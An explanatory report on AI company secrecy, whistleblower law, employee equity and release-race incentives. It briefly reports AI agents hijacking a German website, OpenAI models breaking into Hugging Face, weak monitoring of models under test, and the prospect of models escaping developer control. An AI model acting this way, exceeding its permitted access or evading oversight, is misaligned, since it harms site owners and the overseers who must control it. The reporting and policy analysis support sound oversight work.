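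OpenAI had good reason to investigate. Someone appeared to have revealed a valuable secret, and most employers would worry about disappearing messages sent to a suspected recipient. The company also seems to have tolerated dissent. All three researchers had recently publicly expressed alarm about AI, and Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he could say so.

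The researchers' case is strongest on the outside contacts. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt. Korbak pointed out that many people in the technology industry use disappearing messages as an ordinary precaution. Using them also deletes evidence that might have cleared the researchers. OpenAI told the Journal that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, but it has not publicly identified the secret it believes they mishandled.

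Nobody outside the dispute can therefore tell whether any of the three passed on confidential information, or who leaked the details about Astra. It is also unclear whether OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal as it treated these three. Retaliation would seem more likely if it took no action against the others, while OpenAI's account would be much more credible if its investigators found a secret design in a message. An independent reviewer could read the investigation file and the policies then in force without publishing either.

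Twenty Democratic members of the House asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted answers by 13 November. Their letter also raised a separate case of missing safety information. Citing the New York Times, it said two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives had replied that tests had to move quickly so models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August.

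On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations to assess its safety work from inside. The agreements partly met the letter's first recommendation and weaken the fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. In September Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access", but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes narrower access. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages.

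OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Korbak thought the company was quietly abandoning Altman's promise. Wang had already worried that, after the dismissals, employees would be too scared to tell auditors what was happening.

### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep information private. Publishing an unfixed security flaw or a working jailbreak helps attackers. A company that loses its trade secrets may lose the return on expensive research. Employees and customers are entitled to privacy. Even the current and former AI company employees who signed the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, reproduced by VentureBeat, accepted that people raising concerns should protect trade secrets.

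Protecting a company's reputation is a weaker reason for withholding work, because the public often needs the embarrassing facts to judge the product. Companies rarely state this reason openly, so outsiders have to infer it from how the companies behave.

One useful test is whether the company could remove the sensitive part and publish the rest. For example, it could report that a model helps novices with biology without publishing the instructions the model gave them. By this test, the case for publishing Gebru's paper is very strong, since Google's complaints were about its quality and tone. A company that won't publish even a version without the sensitive details should be able to explain what harm that version would do.

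An outsider can also compare how the company treats good and bad news. A six-month delay on every paper may be excessive but is neutral, whereas a rule that reviewers enforce mainly against unflattering results protects the company's image, whatever its written purpose. The *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind blocked a paper in which its Gemini model did worse than GPT-4 is the kind of evidence that would point to selective enforcement. Outsiders could make the same comparison for OpenAI's economic research if the company disclosed which studies its staff had proposed and which it had published.

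Legitimate reasons for secrecy usually expire. Software makers have less reason to hide a flaw once they have fixed it, and a design stops being a trade secret when competitors publish it. Blumenthal asked OpenAI why it had not disclosed incidents such as the hijacking of a German website by AI agents. Researchers investigating the hijacking suggested that OpenAI knew about it by June and took steps to cut off access. An unfinished investigation or a continuing weakness could justify some delay, but OpenAI would have to show that it had such a reason.

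These tests are hardest to apply when the same fact is both a trade secret and safety information. Competitors could copy the design of a model like Astra, for example, but outside specialists may need to know about it to predict whether monitoring will still work. Anthropic guards such details too, as OpenAI does. In October it told its staff that they could share most information with METR's embedded researchers, but not model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. A company can reduce the conflict by publishing how well its monitors perform on the new model without disclosing the model's design.

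For whatever remains secret, outsiders have to rely on someone who can read it and whom the company can't punish for an unwelcome conclusion. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is one attempt to create such a role. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

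## What does an objector risk, and what protects them?

AI companies give staff much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that employees earn gradually and can sell only at certain times. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An employee who falls out with the company over a release can therefore lose most of their savings as well as their job. Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts made former employees' equity depend on their silence.

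### The agreements people signed on leaving OpenAI

Two kinds of contract limit what AI researchers can say. Most technology companies ask new staff to sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal private information such as model designs and unpublished test results. OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company even if it is true and already public.

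The news site Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's documents gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. Some received papers that expired after seven days. The company could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales at which staff turned their equity into cash. According to the San Francisco Public Press, William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned that February, later told a Senate hearing that people who signed had to "not tell anybody that you'd signed this agreement".

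Daniel Kokotajlo, who later made the Indian test of GPT-4 public, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He said this was about 85% of his family's wealth.

OpenAI backed down within days of Vox's first article. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed because he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and carried his signature. The signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse, though it does not prove he had read the documents closely. OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other. It also dropped the terms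 from its exit papers, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

OpenAI threatened to take equity from departing employees who would not sign a promise to keep quiet. No one has shown that it ever carried out the threat, but the threat could work anyway, because people who feared for their equity signed and said nothing. Outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee was content or had promised to keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, had little law to rely on, and it was press coverage that made the company change.

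### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed by name, and six others signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it. Employees could tell the public, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

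1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. It will give staff an anonymous way to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

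The first principle would have ended OpenAI's exit agreements. The fourth is the hardest for an employer to accept, because it lets employees judge whether the other channels have failed. A researcher who loses an argument about a release may sincerely believe that the process failed. The signatories partly addressed this problem by accepting that staff should first use an anonymous channel if the company provides an adequate one. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate about the technology was important.

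The next month, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to SEC rewards for useful tips and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

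The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. As Gitau and colleagues explain, the SEC does not have to show that a contract actually stopped someone. It has also applied the rule to companies that, like OpenAI at the time, were not publicly traded. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC. It would help an employee who thinks the company misled investors about a model, but not one who thinks the model is dangerous and the company has been honest about it.

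### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the search for leaks

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He had worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had written a memo calling OpenAI's protection of its weights and technical secrets "egregiously insufficient" against foreign spies, and had shared it with board members after a serious security incident. OpenAI's personnel department then gave him a formal warning. According to Aschenbrenner, when the company dismissed him some months later, it told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again.

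OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking. He said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

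Nobody disputes that Aschenbrenner complained to the board or that he sent an internal document to outsiders. The disagreement is about why OpenAI dismissed him, and it could have had more than one reason. The company might have overlooked the document if he had not already annoyed its managers, or it might have dismissed anyone who sent such a document outside. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar documents, but outsiders have not seen that evidence.

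OpenAI has since become better at finding leaks. The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security staff used a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and to employees' messages and emails. They gave it the text of news articles about the company, and it suggested where the information had come from and who could have seen it. A company is entitled to look for someone who is passing its designs to a competitor, but the same search can find an employee who told a journalist about a dangerous test. Staff who know this may decide not to talk to a journalist. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 after a leak inquiry.

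### When the danger is legal

American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, and most of those that cover private companies protect people who report lawbreaking. For example, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report a violation to a government agency or to someone inside the company with authority to deal with it. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect employees of listed companies who disclose fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff may have had this protection since the company listed in November 2026.

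These laws fit AI badly because a release can be both dangerous and legal. Suppose a biologist in San Francisco tests models for a large developer. She believes a model due out next month would help people with little training make a pathogen that could kill thousands. The executives have read her results, think the safeguards are good enough, and have followed the company's safety framework. No rule forbids the release. If she took her results to California's attorney general, the company could fire her. Section 1102.5 alone would not protect her, because she would have no violation to report.

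An objector with a valid legal claim still faces other risks. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google dismissed in 2021, told the Senate that a whistleblower was alone against a company with a great deal of money and lawyers waiting for the whistleblower to make a mistake. She had earlier said she was terrified of never working in technology again. The San Francisco Public Press cites a *Washington Post* report on former Meta employees who went public about the company's conduct and then faced years of unemployment, despite wide coverage of their disclosures.

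### California's SB 53

California partly closed the gap in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The law's protection covers employees at companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold meant to capture the most advanced developers.

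The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

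The biologist's fear fits the first of these. The company could reply that the statute excludes information people can already get "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere, which resembles the argument from marginal risk. But the other source must be something "other than a foundation model", a term that covers any general-purpose AI model, so the company could point to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot.

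She also has to be a "covered employee", meaning that her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include a death caused by stolen weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A biologist who tests for weapons risks should qualify, but it is less clear whether the law protects an engineer who trained the model and happened to see the biologist's results. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, concludes that courts could read the phrase to include most people who work on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. The law does not cover contractors, though companies often hire them to attack and evaluate models before release.

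If the biologist qualifies, she can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee who can investigate. The company may not punish her for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. She can't safely go to a newspaper, because the law does not expressly protect public disclosure. LawAI also doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

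A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Someone who uses it receives monthly updates on the investigation. The company's directors see the reports every quarter, but a director accused in a report does not see it. If only four people work on biological testing, the author of an anonymous report about it may not be hard to guess, and LawAI points out that the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the author.

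If the company dismisses the biologist and she sues, she only has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule would matter a great deal in a dispute like Aschenbrenner's, where the employer has another plausible reason for dismissal. A judge can also order the company to keep her on while the case continues, and must consider whether her dismissal would frighten her colleagues. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so a large developer has more to fear from her lawsuit.

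None of this stops the release. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. The attorney general can pass the objector's report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 gives none of them a new power to block the model.

The biologist would be in a stronger position if she found a violation. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the company's system card falsely said that the model gave novices no useful help with pathogens, she could report the statement as unlawful. So could any other employee, since section 1102.5 covers reports of all violations. The attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million. This route's usefulness depends on what the company has promised, since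 an employee can't easily show a breach of a framework that says only that the company "may consider" a pause.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected many more people, including contractors, company officers and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which compared versions of the bill. Legislators replaced that language between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes. An expert group convened by the governor had recommended in June that the state protect contractors and third parties too. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the reasons for the late changes, and his office would not identify who had asked for them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. He thought protecting too many people would let some use the law unfairly against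 their employers.

The newspaper is right to criticize who qualifies for protection under SB 53, but the law can protect an employee before harm occurs, contrary to the newspaper's claim. The newspaper appears to have confused a critical safety incident, which mostly requires harm, with a catastrophic risk, which requires only that harm be foreseeable. The biologist can therefore report before the launch, but she can't safely report a danger too small to count as catastrophic. LawAI notes that 49 expected deaths would fall below the threshold, as would hundreds of expected deaths in separate incidents. The law also doesn't protect an employee who fears that criminals will direct a model to carry out a cyberattack, however large the attack.

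### New York

New York gives broader protection through an ordinary employment law, section 740 of its Labor Law, which state legislators expanded in 2021. It protects people, including contractors, who report an employer's practice that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI reads it as covering significant harm to even one person. New York relied on section 740 to protect whistleblowers when it passed the RAISE Act, its own law on advanced AI, in December 2025.

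If the biologist worked in New York, she would therefore be protected if she reported the pathogen risk, whatever her job title, and so would the engineer who saw her results. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, which she has already done, though there are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent and serious. As in California, she would have no such protection if she went to a journalist. The law's main limitation is that it covers only people who work in New York, and the largest developers employ most of their researchers elsewhere.

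### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill introduced that May, would bar companies in every state from punishing current or former employees or contractors for reporting an "AI violation" or a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI. An AI violation means either a breach of federal law or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. Employees could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or managers with the authority to act.

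Aschenbrenner's memo was about the first kind of problem, and the bill would protect an employee who took a similar warning to someone with authority to deal with it. The biologist's warning is about the second kind, and the bill's wording may make her harder to protect. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, argue that she would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could claim that almost any response, such as adding a filter, was appropriate. They want Congress to delete the phrase about the company's response, since the law that protects federal employees does not contain it.

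This objection has some force, but the bill also protects reports of conduct that a person "reasonably believes" to be a violation. The biologist would not have to prove that the filter was inadequate, only that she had good grounds for thinking so. She probably would have such grounds if she had shown that a simple prompt defeated it. An employee who knew about the danger but had not seen what the company was doing about it would find it harder to qualify for protection.

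Under the bill, a whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if it had not decided within 180 days. If she won, the company would have to give her back her job and pay twice her lost wages, with interest. No contract could take away these rights or force her into private arbitration. The bill does not mention equity, and courts have disagreed about whether employees can recover unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues also point out that an employee on a work visa could lose the right to stay in the country long before winning a case. They add that the bill leaves out people at independent testing organisations who examine a developer's models without a contract of their own.

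Congress has not passed the whistleblower bill. Its main sponsor, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. BillTrack50 records that the motion to begin debating the Senate's defence bill was withdrawn on 23 July. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but the bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). On 1 December members were still negotiating what to put in the final defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the protections don't pass before the new Congress meets in January, their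 sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state laws in the meantime. It would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has been rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules. The final wording would determine whether California's employees keep the protections in SB 53.

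### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general directive on whistleblowers has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders and board members, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models, has opened a channel for such reports.

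The biologist's disagreement with her managers about the model's safeguards, which in California is about a lawful decision, could in Europe be a report that the company is breaking the law. Like section 1102.5, EU law protects reports of breaches and not of dangers in general. But the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include helping people to make biological weapons. If the safeguards are as weak as she thinks, releasing the model in Europe may be a breach, even though no rule forbids that release by name. The directive also defines a breach to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule.

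The directive can also protect people who go to the press after reporting to the authorities and seeing no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. It can protect people who go directly to the public if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent or obvious, or that the authorities would not deal with it properly. With a month until the launch, the biologist might be able to rely on the condition about imminent danger.

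An objector would have to work in Europe to be confident of these protections. Anyone can send the AI Office a report, but an employee in San Francisco would struggle to use European employment law against an American employer.

### What the companies promise

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Employees can go to managers, company lawyers or an anonymous hotline, and they remain free to contact government agencies. The company promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith.

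Anthropic tied its promises more closely to release decisions. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, it committed to an anonymous process for reporting breaches of it. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the agreements exist. Anthropic had reason to make this second promise, because one of its founders had acknowledged that July that some of its earlier severance agreements contained non-disparagement terms. The founder had told the people who signed them that they were free to discuss safety.

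xAI's framework of August 2025 is narrower and mentions protection for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Google's public code of conduct forbids retaliation against staff who report misconduct, but it covers the whole company and does not set out a process for objecting to a model's release.

Of these, Anthropic's promise about public criticism would give the biologist the most freedom to say she thought a release was reckless, but it would not entitle her to publish her confidential test results. OpenAI's policy would help her report internally, but as the October dismissals showed, employees and managers can disagree about which conversations with outsiders the rules allow. Written policies also depend on enforcement, and the company that made the promise investigates any breach of it, unless the employee can take the dispute to court.

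### The employers' case for confidentiality

Companies have security reasons as well as commercial ones for keeping secrets. Foreign governments want the weights of the best models, and employees are the people best placed to steal them. In September 2026 two senators proposed making large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A company that let every employee decide which secrets to share could hardly meet such a requirement.

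Objectors can also be wrong, or reveal details that help people misuse the model. If the biologist mistakenly tells a newspaper that the model can help kill thousands of people, the company can't correct her without revealing how its safeguards work. Her colleagues may face public anger for a reasonable decision.

These are good arguments for confidentiality agreements, and for sending people first to someone who can check their claims in private, but they do not justify non-disparagement agreements. Someone who says that OpenAI is careless reveals no secret, and the company can answer in public.

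They are also much weaker against reports to a regulator than against reports to the press. California exempts whistleblowers' reports under SB 53 from public-records requests, and tells officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The biologist doesn't suspect a violation, so that law would not protect her, even though the official would keep the secret just as well as if she did.

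Gitau and colleagues propose that Congress also protect disclosures to the public, except of classified information, if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. The biologist would still have to judge whether the danger was serious enough, and a court might later decide that her judgment was unreasonable. Without such a rule, if she reports to the attorney general and the company goes ahead with the launch, she has to stay silent or give up her protection.

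## What pressures shape what researchers say about release?

The law can forbid a company to punish an employee who objects to a release, but many employees with doubts never object. They own shares, respect their colleagues, and often believe that a competitor would behave worse. Nobody has to threaten them, so these pressures are harder to document than a dismissal.

### Company shares

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that its 5,300 employees held a total of $232 billion in shares. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* estimates that about 96% of them held more than $1 million each, and nearly 600 held more than $100 million. People who joined early gained most. Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* calculates that an employee who received options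 on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million once the stock vests.

Most of this wealth is still in shares, which staff can't sell quickly. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most have to set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days.

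Suppose an engineer has shares worth $20 million and sells 10% on the first day. A month later she persuades the company to delay a model, and the share price falls by 5%. Her remaining $18 million in shares loses $900,000 in value. She may never calculate this loss, but the money gives her a reason to hope that the model is safe, and that hope can affect how she reads an ambiguous test result.

Employees who plan to give their money away have a similar incentive. Anthropic lets staff hired before 17 May 2024 pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity and adds three shares for each one pledged, so a pledge worth $1 million becomes a gift of $4 million. If the share price halves, the gift is worth $2 million less.

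Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that staff shareholdings could also affect who wins a dispute over a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect the company's mission and can appoint four of its seven directors. The seven founders can dissolve the trust if a majority of voting shareholders agree. Tallarita thought founders and employees might use that power if the trustees wanted to hold a model back for more tests.

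Money can also make people freer to speak. An engineer with $2 million in the bank can afford to lose her job. Daniel Kokotajlo was in a much weaker position in 2024, when he risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. The listing didn't silence everyone at Anthropic, since some employees told Axios about their fears within days of it. But we can't tell from a news report whether others kept quiet because of their shares.

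According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has worried that large sums of money could make it harder to retain staff who are committed to the mission. The company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero, though most candidates can probably guess which answer it wants.

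### Loyalty and influence

Amodei told investors that Anthropic had been disciplined about rejecting technically brilliant people who didn't fit its culture. That probably helps it recruit people who care about safety, but people chosen for similar values may also share blind spots.

Zarkesh, a researcher who left Anthropic around the beginning of September, argued in an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December that the company justifies building ever stronger models largely by its distrust of competitors, which gives it a reason to keep thinking badly of them. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* reports that he had described the company's culture as a "hive mind" while he still worked there. He also praised its altruistic recruits and called Amodei a caring leader, so he doesn't seem to have written out of bitterness. If he is right, an Anthropic employee who says that OpenAI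 might behave responsibly is questioning the reason her colleagues give for their work.

Employees also worry about using up their influence. If an engineer objects to every launch, managers may stop inviting her to the meetings where they decide what to release. Saving her credibility for a serious case is sensible, but each new model can seem not quite serious enough to object to.

Companies reason in the same way about their own influence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. They include Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place" and the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including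 the delay of Mythos and its clash with the Pentagon. Those decisions are good evidence that the company will sometimes give up revenue for its principles, but it can't give up very much if it thinks it must stay ahead.

### The rival who would release anyway

Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation post that Anthropic's staff "believe no one else will act responsibly" (reproduced in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares AI companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

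Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each have a risky new model. Each can release it now or wait until it is safer. In the table, the first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers are invented and include both profit and safety.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

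If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. So both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

This is a serious argument, and a researcher can accept it without being greedy or careless. But it depends on numbers that could be wrong in several ways.

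The most important number is the 4, which is based on the assumption that a laboratory gains from releasing a risky model while its competitor waits. If the model is likely to escape its developer's control, winning the race may be worth much less. If the 4 becomes a 2, A should wait if it expects B to wait, but release if it expects B to release. A's choice then depends on how far it trusts B. If *p* is the probability that B waits, A can expect 3*p* from waiting and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from releasing, so waiting is better if *p* is more than one half.

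On these numbers, the distrust Zarkesh described can itself cause the race. Two laboratories that would prefer to wait will both release if each thinks the other probably won't wait. Better information about competitors would help. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside reviewers check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Publishing the results would give competitors evidence that the company was taking precautions, and could reduce the pressure to release untested models.

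A penalty can also make waiting the better choice. If a regulator imposed a penalty of 2 on any laboratory that released early, the original 4 would become 2 and the 1 would become −1, so waiting would be better whatever the other laboratory did. Companies could also agree on a penalty or a timetable among themselves. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote a letter asking them to do this (New York State Assembly, 2026). But Benton (2026) points out in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could currently be liable under antitrust law.

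The argument also fails if no competitor is close to releasing a comparable model, or if a release helps competitors catch up. It is about whether to release a model, so a competitor's recklessness can't justify an engineer leaving a dangerous test result out of the report to her own executives.

In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson questions the argument's basic premise, asking why a sudden leap in AI abilities would be any safer because it happened at Anthropic first. Anthropic could answer that a careful company is more likely to notice trouble and stop. That answer is persuasive only if the company would accept what it would lose by stopping when it was furthest ahead.

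### The regard of other researchers

Researchers also care about their peers' opinion of them, and for most of the field's history they earned respect by publishing. A scientist who keeps a result secret gets little credit for it outside their company. This pressure often favours release. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, many machine-learning researchers accused it of seeking attention.

The desire to do admired work can also affect what a scientist believes about its dangers. Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, wrote in the online publication Transformer that he had long played down colleagues' warnings. He called this motivated reasoning and said he had believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. Bengio was a university professor, so company shares can't explain why he played down the warnings.

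The field may have been more willing to accept restraint than the reaction to GPT-2 suggested. In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, the political scientist Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. About 17% responded, or 524 people, and a clear majority of them agreed that institutions doing machine-learning research should assess the potential harms of work before publishing it.

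The survey's response rate was low, and people interested in ethics may have been more likely to answer. Supporting review in general is also easier than accepting a review that blocks your own paper. Respondents who supported review were not endorsing secrecy, since most papers would presumably pass. The survey predates GPT-3 and the commercial race that followed, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

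### What newer surveys can tell

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask staff at the leading developers whether companies should publish model weights, or whether they trust their employer's reporting channels. The closest recent evidence covers other questions or other workers.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared for their reputations. This fits the other evidence about social pressure. But "AI workers" can include people who add a chatbot to a shop's website, so the result may be weak evidence about the few hundred people who test the most advanced models.

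Fear of reporting is common outside AI too. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) draws on responses from more than 1,000 Americans. A third said that fear of negative consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct, and more than 40% did not know about government programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers. Outten & Golden is a law firm with a whistleblower practice, so it has an interest in the subject. If AI researchers are like other American workers, a lack of complaints at a company is not good evidence that nobody is worried.

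A favourable staff survey may not be much better evidence. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) studied a management consulting firm where employees filled in a questionnaire and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of the 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, the employee gave a favourable rating and then raised a substantial concern. Employees also softened their criticisms and avoided assigning blame. The sample is small and comes from a different industry, but an AI company that asks staff to rate its safety culture from one to five could easily get favourable ratings from people who have substantial concerns.

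Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell an outside auditor about problems they have not mentioned to senior management, but also warn that staff may censor themselves.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The statement warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

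The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted one to be possible later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

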